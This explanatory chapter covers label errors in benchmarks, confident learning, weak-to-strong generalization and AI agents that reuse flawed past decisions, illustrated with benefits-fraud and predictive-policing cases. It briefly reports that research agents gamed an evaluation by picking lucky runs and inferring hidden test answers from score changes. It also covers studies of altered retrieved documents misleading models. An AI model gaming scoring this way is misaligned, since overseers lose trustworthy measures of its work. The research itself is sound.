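Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied the method to ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. Five paid online workers reviewed each flagged item, except in the two largest sets, where workers reviewed a random sample of the flagged items. An item counted as an error if fewer than three of the five thought its label was right. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged items, and at least 3.3% of all labels were wrong. The error rate ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% for QuickDraw, a set of doodles. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs, the method flagged 5,440 of 50,000 test images and the workers confirmed errors in 2,916, about 6% of the test images.

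These are minimum figures because nobody had checked the unflagged items. To find what the method had missed, the researchers had experts review 1,934 ImageNet images, about half of them unflagged. The experts found something wrong with 16% of the unflagged labels. Since 89% of the whole set was unflagged, that adds about 14 points to the error rate, bringing it to about 20%. By that count, the method had missed roughly 70% of the errors. In over half of the missed errors, the given label and another both fit the picture, so many were not outright mistakes.

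Correcting the ImageNet labels left the overall ranking of 34 models largely unchanged, but nearly reversed their order on the mislabelled images alone. NASNet, a large model, ranked 1st on those images against the original labels and 29th against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, went from 34th to 1st. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at learning the labellers' consistent mistakes, though they didn't establish the cause. The choice of images may also explain some of the reversal. The candidates were images where a ResNet-50 model's predictions differed from the labels, which favours models that make similar predictions, and ResNet-50 itself rose to 2nd.

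The reversal would matter more in a dataset with more errors. The corrected images made up 2.9% of the ImageNet test set used in this comparison. If they made up 9%, ResNet-18 would be more accurate than ResNet-50 overall, but ResNet-50 would still score higher on the original labels.

### Two years of re-judging

RVL-CDIP is the standard test for software that sorts documents by type. It has 16 categories, such as letter, memo, invoice and résumé, and its pages come from an archive that tobacco companies released through litigation. Nobody published definitions of the categories, and library staff probably assigned the labels. The best reported score is 98.8%.

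Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, report a review of all 400,000 labels. They first read 16,000 pages and wrote criteria for each category. Seven undergraduate volunteers then spent about two years checking whether each page met the criteria for its assigned category. The project lead re-examined every "no" and "unsure" answer and a sample of the "yes" answers. Agreement was fairly good (kappa = 0.74) on 1,500 pages that several people judged.

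About 10.5% of the labels in RVL-CDIP were wrong. Of all pages, 5.2% fitted none of the 16 categories, 3.8% belonged in a different one, and 1.5% fitted more than one. The error rate was 31% for letters and 1.5% for résumés. The mistakes were also systematic. Of the 3,878 letters that reviewers moved to another category, 84% became memos, and 87% of the relabelled invoices became budgets.

Some of these corrections are more convention than fact. Scanned cheques, for example, appeared under both "budget" and "invoice", and the reviewers assigned them all to "budget" because cheques were more common there. Larson and Leach say that their rate measures errors against their own criteria, and that another team would draw some boundaries differently, especially between letters and memos. The reviewers could also see the old labels, which may have led them to accept some wrong ones.

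In an earlier, much smaller review in 2023, the researchers found problems with 9.8% of the labels in a sample of 16,000 training pages, close to the 10.45% that the full review found for the same part of the collection.

### What the wrong labels did to the scores

The reviewers moved 1,166 of the 40,000 test pages to another category. Larson and Leach scored models trained on the original labels against both the original and the corrected labels. They left the 3,553 test pages with no single settled category out of the corrected set. LayoutLMv3 uses a page's words, their positions and the page image. The other model in the table is a simple classifier based on word frequencies.

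| Model | Score on original labels | Score on corrected labels | Old label repeated on the 1,166 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLMv3 | 94.8% | 94.6% | 75.8% |
| Word-frequency classifier | 88.9% | 91.2% | 56.8% |

The correction cuts LayoutLMv3's lead from 5.9 points to 3.4. Its repeated-error rate is higher, so it had gained more from the wrong labels.

A model that scores 98.8% must also repeat many of the errors in the labels. It disagrees with the labels on only 480 of the 40,000 test pages. Even if all 480 were among the 1,166 relabelled pages, it would still have given the old, wrong answer on the other 686, or 59% of them.

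Models can predict wrong labels partly because of marks unrelated to a document's type. During the litigation, someone stamped identification codes on most pages, and a classifier that uses only those codes is right 69% of the time. The codes reflect where a page sat in the archive, which is related to the label it received. When Larson and Leach erased the codes, the image-based models lost 12 to 18 points on the 3,553 pages with no settled category, but only 2 to 4 points on the rest.

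### Why confident learning missed most of the errors

Larson and Leach then ran confident learning on the 40,000 test pages, using each of eleven models trained on the original labels of the 320,000 training pages. The human review had found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of the test pages. Confident learning estimated an error rate of 2.0% to 6.0%, depending on the model. It flagged 2% to 7% of the pages. About half of the flagged labels were wrong, but the method found only 10.5% to 22.8% of all the wrong labels. Among letters, where 31% of the test labels were wrong, it caught about one error in eight.

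The method caught 11% to 26% of the errors on pages that had a correct category. This was little better than its result on pages that fit no category, which might seem an unfair test because the method looks for a better label and those pages don't have one.

According to the researchers, the method missed the errors because they were frequent, systematic and of the same kind in the training, validation and test pages, so testing on held-back pages couldn't expose them. Suppose page 4 in the earlier example is a memo on headed paper, and the archive's staff nearly always filed those as letters. A model trained on their labels might give it a 0.90 probability of being a letter. The threshold for letters would rise to 0.875, page 4 would pass it, and the method would find no errors.

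LayoutLMv3, the most accurate of the eleven models on the original labels, produced the lowest estimate and caught the fewest errors. A model that is more accurate on those labels can make this kind of error harder to find because it learns the error more thoroughly.

Larson and Leach describe their general conclusion as a hypothesis that one collection supports well. A little evidence from other collections also supports it. The ImageNet experts found that most errors had gone unflagged, and *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the errors confident learning found in CIFAR-10, another set of photographs, didn't match those that people recognised.

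The ranking is still useful for deciding what to review first. Among the 4,719 lowest-ranked test pages, 35% to 40% had a wrong label, about three times the rate in a random selection. The estimated error rate is much less useful, because a random sample of 400 test pages would have put the rate at about 12%, plus or minus 3 percentage points.

### Records left by one faulty program

A faulty program's errors are likely to be harder to detect than those in RVL-CDIP, because a program repeats its mistake more consistently than a library's staff would. In Michigan, for example, averaging a quarter's wages over every week made truthful claimants look dishonest. If 1,000 honest people lost their jobs partway through a quarter, and the program marked 950 of them as fraud while clerks intervened for the other 50, a model trained on these records would learn that such cases are fraud about 95% of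 the time.

Confident learning will then accept all 950 wrong findings. If the threshold for fraud is below 0.95, it will also flag the 50 correct records as errors. An agency that let software change the flagged records would accuse the only 50 people whom the old system had treated properly.

The overall error rate wouldn't reveal this, because all the errors fall on one recognisable group, which may be a tiny share of all claims. The method would work better if the model couldn't see whatever triggered the faulty rule, because the errors would then look scattered. But hiding that information might also hide the evidence needed to judge the case, as it would with wages.

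### Bringing in outside knowledge

A model that wasn't trained on the faulty labels can't have learned their errors. Larson and Leach tested several such models, giving them only the names of the 16 categories. The best was Jev 1.13, a commercial model that chooses from a list of options. Given the page images, it matched 72.1% of the original test labels, and 79.0% after pages with wrong or doubtful labels were removed.

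Those two scores show how well Jev would do as an error detector. It disagrees with about 11,200 of the 40,000 labels. About a third of those are wrong, which is about 80% of all the wrong labels in the set. LayoutLMv3 disagrees with only about 2,100 labels. About half of those are wrong, which is less than a quarter of the total. On the 1,166 relabelled pages, Jev's prediction matched the reviewers' corrected category about 60% of the time, compared with 16% for LayoutLMv3. Jev is a much worse classifier by the usual score, and its list would take far longer to check, but it finds over three times as many of the errors.

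In *Adjudicator* (2025), You and Paul went further by giving language models a structured source of facts to reason from. Their system, built at Google, has three copies of a language model vote on whether a label is wrong. The first judges whether the item's description fits its category, the second looks for unlikely pairings, and the third uses a knowledge graph, a map of how the categories relate to one another. They tested it on 1,000 product listings from *AlleNoise* (2024), a collection of over 500,000 product titles with mistakes made by real users of an online marketplace. Half of the 1,000 had a wrong category.

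| System | Precision | Share of errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language model | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Panel without the graph | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Panel with the graph | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The 0.99 score doesn't show that the system can find unknown errors, because its input depended on the correct answers. For each listing, the software measured the distance on the graph between the category on file and the correct category, which the researchers already knew. The distance is zero whenever the category on file is right. The third model was instructed to vote "error" whenever the distance was above zero, and that vote alone was enough to flag the listing. The system caught all 485 errors with a distance above zero, but only 3 of the other 15, where the two category names had the same last part. A single line of code that flagged any distance above zero would have scored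 about 0.98.

You and Paul describe the result as an upper bound that depends on a clean graph. But an agency with faulty records has no list of correct categories, and if it had one, it could find the errors by comparing that list with its records. A usable version would have to check each record against the source documents.

The panel without the graph gives a fairer measure of what language models can do here, since it was given only the listing and the category on file. It found 45% of the errors and wrongly flagged about 8% of the correct labels. About 15% of labels in the full collection are wrong, so at those rates only about half of the flagged listings would really be errors.

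## Training a model on a weaker system's labels

Developers who can't find the wrong records often train on them anyway. A document classifier trained on RVL-CDIP's faulty labels repeated the old label on three-quarters of the pages that reviewers had moved to another category. An X-ray model trained on software-extracted labels performed well compared with radiologists. A model can therefore copy the errors in its training labels or become more accurate than the system that produced them.

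Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI posed this question in its current form in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They were concerned with a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As a stand-in, they used a small language model to supervise a large one. An agency that trains a modern model on an old program's output has a similar set-up.

### The experiment

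1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels for one task. This is the supervisor.
2. Run it on new cases and keep its answers as labels, including the wrong ones.
3. Fine-tune a much larger model on those labels alone. This is the student.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels. This is the ceiling.

Both models had already been through pre-training, meaning general training on a very large body of text. The researchers then measured how much of the gap between supervisor and ceiling the student had closed:

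performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied the supervisor exactly would also be right 60% of the time, so it would recover none of the gap.

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing, but the size of the gain depended on the task.

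| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, above 40% when the two models were close in size |
| Predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% |

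Burns and colleagues point out that the language results may be too optimistic because the large models had probably seen similar questions in pre-training. They ran a partial check with image models that had never seen a classification label. One of these models, trained on labels from an older classifier that was right on 56.6% of photographs, reached 64.2%. The same model reached 74.9% when trained on correct labels, so the classifier's labels recovered about 41% of the gap between 56.6% and 74.9%.

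### How much the student copies

With ordinary training, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have repeated some of the supervisors' errors. Larger students repeated fewer of these errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to fit them.

Copying also increased during training. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell, sometimes before the end of the first pass through the training set. On the language tasks, stopping when true accuracy peaked would have recovered 15 more points of the gap than training to the end, but finding that peak required correct labels. Stopping when agreement with the supervisor's labels peaked recovered about 10 points less than stopping at the true peak.

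Burns and colleagues reduced the copying with a confidence loss, which changes the answer that training pushes the student towards. Ordinary training uses the supervisor's label. The confidence loss uses a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own current answer, rounded to yes or no

Suppose the supervisor gives a 0.9 probability of fraud, and the student's current probability is low enough to round to 0, or "no fraud". With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.9, or 0.225. The supervisor's label is "fraud", but the student's training target is now closer to "no fraud". The researchers raised α from zero over the first fifth of training, so that the student could first learn the task from the labels.

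For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. But if the student has already learned the supervisor's error and its own answer rounds to "yes", the target becomes 0.975, and training reinforces the error.

### Random errors wash out and systematic ones don't

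Each training case nudges the model's internal weights towards its label. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) explains that nudges from random errors point in many directions and largely cancel, while nudges from a consistent error add up.

In that paper's test, the researchers changed a share of the image labels to the next class on the list, so that any given class was always mislabeled as the same other class. The model's accuracy fell little when the share was small but collapsed when it was large. Random errors at similarly high rates did far less harm.

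A model can learn the correct answers from faulty labels if the correct answer is still the most common label for each recognisable kind of case. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) tested this on handwritten digits, adding 20 noisy labels for every clean one. Models still learned the digits, even when the noise favoured particular wrong answers, as long as the correct label was slightly more likely than any other. *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and DNN* (2018) likewise found that errors do little harm when spread evenly and much more when concentrated.

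Burns and colleagues compared two types of label error, using science questions and a simplified student. When the supervisor's errors followed a pattern that the student could reproduce exactly, the student was barely more accurate than the supervisor. When they instead flipped correct labels at random to give the same error rate, the student became much more accurate than its labels. When the labels contained both types of error, the student removed the random errors and kept the patterned ones.

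In another test, the researchers flipped the labels of the longest questions. The student learned this error much faster than it learned a real supervisor's mistakes. When they instead wrote the supervisor's answer into each question, ordinary training recovered almost none of the gap (0.002 on average, where 1 is the whole gap). A fraud model whose input includes the old finding from the claimant's file is in much the same position.

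Structured errors sometimes do less harm than random ones. *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) trained models on pictures from web searches, where a search for cats returned mostly toy guns. The models fitted these errors faster than random ones but lost less accuracy from them, probably because the test set contained no toy guns. Errors from a faulty rule in a benefits system are different, because the people the rule misjudges keep applying and the model will have to judge them too.

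### When the faulty rule is the simplest pattern

Suppose an agency trains a model on 10,000 claims decided by Michigan's averaging rule, under which anyone who reported less than their average pay for the quarter received a fraud finding. For simplicity, every false report counts as fraud.

| Kind of claim | Claims | True answer | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported earnings match the average | 8,500 | No fraud | No fraud |
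| Reported less, because the job had ended | 1,200 | No fraud | Fraud |
| Reported less, and hid the earnings | 300 | Fraud | Fraud |

The rule "anyone who reports less than the average committed fraud" needs one comparison and matches all 10,000 records. The correct rule also needs the weekly pay figures, and it matches only 8,800. Training rewards matches, so it favours the faulty rule. The resulting model would score 100% on held-out records but be right in 88% of cases.

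If the same 1,200 errors fell at random, about 12% of each kind of claim would have the wrong answer. The correct answer would still be the most common in all three rows, and no simple rule would match the records better than the correct one.

Stopping training early probably wouldn't help here. Early stopping works when a model learns the correct pattern before it learns the errors, and in this example the error is easier to learn.

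### What later studies found

EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, repeated the experiment with a small Qwen model supervising Llama 3 8B. The students beat their supervisors on all 21 datasets that could show a difference. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21, which could be chance. It also did little for models of this size in the OpenAI experiments. Neither removing the 10% of labels that looked most suspicious nor relabelling the data with the student's own answers reliably helped.

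Training a student model on more of its teacher's labels can reduce its advantage over the teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that a larger student beats its teacher only when the teacher's output is limited, and that with enough output the student merely matches the teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds similarly, in a simple mathematical model, that the gain shrinks towards zero once the teacher has labelled enough cases. An agency with millions of old decisions to train on may therefore be in a worse position than the laboratories that ran these experiments.

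Much of the student's advantage comes from pre-training. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows mathematically that a student can learn the easy parts of a task from its teacher and take the hard parts from its own earlier training. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds pre-training necessary, though its proof uses a simplified model of pre-training. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds that a student doesn't repeat errors that fall outside its main internal representations, however closely it fits the labels. A gap between two pay figures is probably easy for any modern model to represent, so this effect offers little protection against the averaging rule.

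The largest reported gains came in April 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues first spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and recovered at most 23% of the gap. They then set nine AI agents on the problem, and in five days the agents found a method that recovered 97%. That method also worked on mathematics and coding tasks, but another of the agents' methods failed on coding. When the researchers applied a third method to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, within the noise. They suspect they hadn't drawn out the larger model's own judgements well enough.

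### Models that make the same mistakes

A student can correct its supervisor only where the two would make different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this with a score called CAPA. On a yes-or-no question, using only the models' final answers, it is

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

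The expected agreement is how often two systems with the given accuracies would agree if their errors were independent. In the earlier example with 3,000 wrong records out of 10,000, the AI that repeated half the errors was 80% accurate and agreed with the records 80% of the time. Independent errors would give 62% agreement, so its CAPA is 0.18/0.38, or 0.47. The system that repeated 300 errors was 88% accurate and agreed with the records 64% of the time, against an expected 65.2%. Its CAPA is about −0.03, so its errors were nearly independent of the errors in the records.

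Goel and colleagues found that, across 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets, student models gained more on tasks where they differed more from their weaker supervisors. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Kim and colleagues found the same trend, and that models from the same developer or with the same base architecture share more errors.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. The comparison is rough, because the human range comes from other research and a surprising event makes all forecasters wrong together. But it suggests that records labelled by one company's model may be poor training data for another company's model, as well as for its own successor.

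### Remedies and the evidence for them

In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on a small model's labels and then on correct ones. They assumed that a correct label costs $1 and a small model's label $0.10, and looked for the best mix of the two at each budget.

| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
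| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Old records are nearly free, so an agency might train a model on them first and then on adjudicated cases. But the weak labels in the experiments came from a small model, whose mistakes are less consistent than a program's. The adjudicated cases also have to include the kind of claim that the program got wrong. A random sample of 135 of the 10,000 claims would include only about 16 people whose jobs had ended. Mallen and Belrose got slightly better results at some budgets by choosing cases where the model had low confidence, but a model that has learned a faulty rule will give its wrong answers with high confidence.

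If reviewers correct 50 of the 1,200 wrong records and leave the other 1,150 in the training data, reweighting must count each corrected case 23 times as much as an ordinary one to balance the uncorrected ones. Without clean cases, reweighting relies on the model's own confidence. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied supervisors that had learned a shortcut, such as identifying a bird from the background. They retrained each student on the cases it was most confident about, using a loss that penalises disagreement with the labels less harshly. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons.

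Burns and colleagues had less success with a similar idea. Training only on the supervisor's most confident labels helped when about 60% of the labels were right and stopped helping at 70% to 80%. Confidence is a poor guide to which of the averaging rule's labels are right, because the rule assigns the same confidence to honest and dishonest claimants. Liu and colleagues also found that adding more of the under-represented cases reduced the student's gain when the supervisor had learned the shortcut, presumably because the supervisor labelled those cases badly.

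Wen and colleagues' agents found a method that estimates how likely a label is to be wrong in each kind of case, then combines the label with the larger model's own prediction. The method recovered 78% of the gap on chat preferences but gained only half a point on Claude Sonnet 4.

Suppose the larger model estimates a 20% chance that a claim is fraudulent, and the old program labeled it as fraud. If the program flagged 95% of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest ones, Bayes' rule raises the chance to 83%. If it flagged 95% of both honest and fraudulent claims from people who had lost their jobs, its label provides no information about those claims, and the chance stays at 20%. The method is sound when these error rates are right. Adjudicated cases can provide them, but estimating them from the larger model's predictions assumes that those predictions are accurate.

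Michigan could drop the affected records by excluding the findings that MiDAS issued automatically between 2013 and 2015. Canada cannot do this with Phoenix, whose records have contained errors since it began. Dropping a type of case can also remove examples the model needs. Removing everyone who reported less than the average, for instance, would remove all 300 genuine frauds from the example. In a related chess experiment, Burns and colleagues trained models on correct answers to easy puzzles only. The models improved overall but not on hard puzzles.

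**Training on rules instead of outcomes.** When a written rule settles the answer, as with federal pay in Canada, a developer can program the calculation and use the model only to read documents. This is the safest remedy for averaged wages. For less mechanical judgements, the developer can put the rules in the model's instructions, or generate practice cases and label them by applying the rules. The experiments give some support for not using old outcomes. Some chess students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. In the chatbot task, training students on the text of the answers without the preference labels raised recovery by about 10 to 20 points.

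### Measuring the repeated-error rate

An evaluator can measure copying by testing the new system on cases where the old rule and the correct rule give different answers. In the example, these are the 1,200 claims from people whose jobs had ended. A random sample of 200 from all 10,000 claims would contain about 24 of them. If the new system repeated the old error on 30% of those 24, the margin of error would be 18 points. Drawing all 200 from the 1,200 reduces the margin to about 6 points.

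A low rate isn't enough, because a system that never finds fraud would have a rate of zero. Testing the system on pairs of cases that differ only in the fact that separates the two rules solves this. The two Michigan claimants who each earned $5,200 in the quarter are such a pair, if both reported no earnings for the last nine weeks.

| Weekly pay | Correct rule | Old rule | System that never finds fraud |
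|---|---|---|---|
| $1,300 for four weeks, then nothing | No fraud | Fraud | No fraud |
| $400 for all 13 weeks | Fraud | Fraud | No fraud |

Only a system that uses the weekly figures gets both claims in a pair right. The evaluator should also test the model on the same pairs before training it on the records. If the model flags 8% of the honest claims as fraudulent before training and 30% afterwards, the training accounts for the increase.

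If nobody knows the old rule but the program still runs, the evaluator can change one fact at a time and see which changes alter the output. If the program is gone, an adjudicated sample of its records can show which kinds of cases it got wrong.

The test should be repeated at several points in training, because copying tends to increase as training continues. Developers can use the results to decide when to stop, but they need fresh cases for the final figure. Wen and colleagues put no limit on how often their agents could submit answers for scoring, and the agents selected runs that had scored well by chance and worked out some of the hidden test answers from changes in the score.

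## AI agents that reuse past decisions

An AI assistant can repeat errors from old records even if it was never trained on those records. Many assistants look up similar past cases while they work, and some save their own finished cases to look up later.

### How an agent stores and follows past cases

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, experimented on three agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using tools. One answers clinicians' questions by writing code that searches health records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks from network traffic. Each keeps a memory, a list of past tasks and the answers to them, and handles a new task like this:

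1. The agent compares the new task with those in memory and picks the most similar (one to four, depending on the agent).
2. The model reads those tasks and their stored answers as examples.
3. The model answers the new task.
4. The agent either saves the new task and answer or discards them, according to a rule that the developer chose.

The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's answer resembled the stored answer. This helps when the stored answer is right, but when it is wrong, the agent tends to repeat the mistake. If the agent saves that result, its memory then contains the mistake twice.

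The researchers compared four rules for saving. The table shows the share of tasks each agent got right. The driving agent got a task right if it planned a path close enough to the reference path.

| What the agent saves | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Answers that an AI judge accepts | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
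| Answers that match the correct one | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Saving everything was worse than saving nothing, especially for the driving agent, which started with 180 good examples and then added its own mistakes to them. The AI judge nearly doubled the health agent's accuracy, but the driving agent did worse with the judge than if it had saved nothing.

In another test, the researchers added random errors to the driving agent's starting examples. Its performance dropped sharply within 500 tasks, even though it saved no new examples. An agency that loads its old files into an assistant on the first day would be in a similar position.

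Deleting bad entries also helped when the agent's results were checked against the correct answers. Under one rule, the agent deleted a stored case once it had used the case several times with poor results on average. This raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% for the health agent and from 63.3% to 67.7% for the network agent. When an AI judge evaluated the results instead, the network agent's accuracy fell from 60.7% to 53.1%.

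The best results all depended on an answer key, which the researchers used to simulate a careful human check. If an agency used its old records as the key, the same rules would save answers that repeat the old errors and delete answers that correct them.

### Wrong precedents, documents and lessons

Some assistants search an organisation's existing files instead of a memory of their own. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, tested how much the decisions recorded in such files influence models. They wrote 65 borderline refund, warranty and claim requests under nine published policies, and showed models each request alongside three near-copies that already had decisions.

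In one request, a guest asks Airbnb for a refund because the hot water runs out after ten minutes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in three of six tries when it saw no past cases. When it saw three weaker requests marked as denied, it never approved the refund. When the same three requests were marked as approved instead, it approved the refund all six times.

Across all the requests, changing the marks in this way raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39 points, Claude Haiku 5.5's by 28, GPT-6 Luna's by 23 and Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 11. The researchers detected no such effect in the larger Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The effect would probably be smaller on clear-cut requests, since the researchers had picked requests that DeepSeek sometimes approved and sometimes rejected.

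Instructions can also affect how far a model trusts what it retrieves. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (*RAG-Stress*, 2026) altered one statement in a document so that it supported a wrong answer, then gave the document to models that had answered the question correctly without it. On one set of trivia questions, GPT-5.6 switched to the wrong answer about 20% of the time when told to treat documents as the main source of truth, and about 8% of the time when free to use its own knowledge. When the documents were unaltered, the stricter instruction didn't make the seven commercial models more accurate on average.

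*IRB* (2026) gives some counter-evidence, because the reasoning models it tested made fewer errors when retrieval went wrong. But models can resist a false document about trivia because they may already know the answer, whereas they won't already know the facts in a payroll or benefits file.

Other agents store lessons, short pieces of advice that a model writes after finishing a task. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested such lessons on 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without a memory. The model wrote lessons from the correct solutions to the puzzles, updating its notes after each one. After ten rounds it solved only about 53% of them. Writing lessons from all the solutions at once did not cause a drop, so the repeated rewriting caused it.

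Deleting a bad lesson may not be enough either, because the agent can derive it again from the log of what it did while following the lesson (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, *More Memory, Worse Agents*, 2026). In their experiments, agents that discarded each lesson after a single use had success rates 3 to 28 points higher than agents that kept the lessons.

### How an error comes to confirm itself

A single wrong record can spread through an office in five steps:

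1. A new claim arrives, and the assistant retrieves the most similar old ones, which an earlier system decided by a faulty rule.
2. The assistant proposes the same answer.
3. A busy reviewer sees a draft that fits past practice and approves it.
4. The system stores the decision, now with a person's approval attached.
5. The next similar claim brings up both the old record and the new one, so the wrong answer seems better supported.

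Suppose a system stores 100 claims from honest people whose jobs ended partway through a quarter, and 80 of them are wrongly recorded as fraud. Another 100 such claims arrive each month. For each new claim, the assistant retrieves three stored claims at random and drafts the decision that most of them received. Reviewers correct a fixed share of the wrong drafts and never change a right one, and the system stores every final decision.

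If w is the share of stored claims that are wrong, the chance that at least two of the three are wrong is

3w² − 2w³

At 80%, this comes to 89.6%, so the assistant is wrong more often than the records it copies.

| Month | Wrong decisions if reviewers catch 5% | Share of store wrong | Wrong decisions if reviewers catch 20% | Share of store wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 80% | | 80% |
| 1 | 85 | 83% | 72 | 76% |
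| 2 | 87 | 84% | 68 | 73% |
| 3 | 89 | 85% | 66 | 71% |
| 4 | 89 | 86% | 64 | 70% |
| 5 | 90 | 87% | 63 | 69% |

With the weaker reviewers, the store contains about 520 wrong findings after five months, and 440 of them derive from the original 80. In the fifth month, the assistant's drafts match the final decisions 95% of the time, but only about 5% of the drafts are right. An evaluator who used recent approved decisions as reference labels would report an excellent score.

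With the better reviewers the error fades, but very slowly. It can persist only if (1 − k)(3w² − 2w³) is at least w, where w is the share of precedents that are wrong and k is the share of wrong drafts that reviewers catch. Since 3w − 2w² is at most 9/8, k must be below about 11%. The model is crude, and the error would fade faster if the assistant sometimes overruled its precedents.

### How many errors reviewers catch

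Reviewers in most experiments catch more than 11% of wrong suggestions, but they still miss many. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers gave the correct rating only 19.8% of the time, down from 79.7%. Very experienced readers did better, but their share of correct ratings still dropped to 45.5%, from 82.3%.

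People seem to do better when they commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Pathology experts did this in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side 67 times, correcting 29 mistakes and turning 38 right answers into wrong ones. Those 38 are 7% of all assessments, but this understates how often the experts accepted wrong advice, because the AI was right in some of the 560. Time pressure didn't make these switches more frequent, but it made the experts' estimates less accurate. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a similar design with people from the US Military Academy and the general public, who switched to wrong advice in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other.

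People are also less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion when the correction takes extra effort, according to a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This matters in an office where approving a draft takes one click but rejecting it means writing a new decision.

The best counter-example comes from courts, in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). Default judgments are rulings against people who don't respond to a lawsuit. Reviewers using an assistant that cited the documents behind its answers made 62% fewer errors on one requirement than reviewers working alone, and were 24% to 34% faster on most requirements. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that nine studies found people relying too much on automation and four did not, with weaker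 evidence of overreliance among experts doing their usual work.

Experienced pay or claims staff may therefore catch a good share of errors if they can see the evidence. They can't catch an error that is also in that evidence, such as a wrong start date that the Canadian pay assistant copied from Phoenix into its summary.

### The same loop in predictive policing

Researchers described a similar loop before language-model agents existed. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a real crime-prediction algorithm on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, Lum's summary for HRDAG, explains that police record more crime where they patrol more, so an algorithm trained on their records learns where they have patrolled. The Oakland algorithm would have sent officers almost exclusively to lower-income, minority neighbourhoods, although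 public health data suggested that drug use was much more widespread. According to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*, the algorithm would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people.

Lum and Isaac then assumed that the extra patrols would raise recorded crime by 20% and fed the increase back into the algorithm. Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* reports that the algorithm became far more confident in its predictions.

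*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with an urn of coloured balls, one for each recorded crime, with red for area A and black for area B. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols that area. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The paper proves that if patrols find a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, the officer will eventually go almost only to B. If the two areas have equal crime, the final mix depends on the starting balls and on luck, so no one can tell from the records that the areas are alike.

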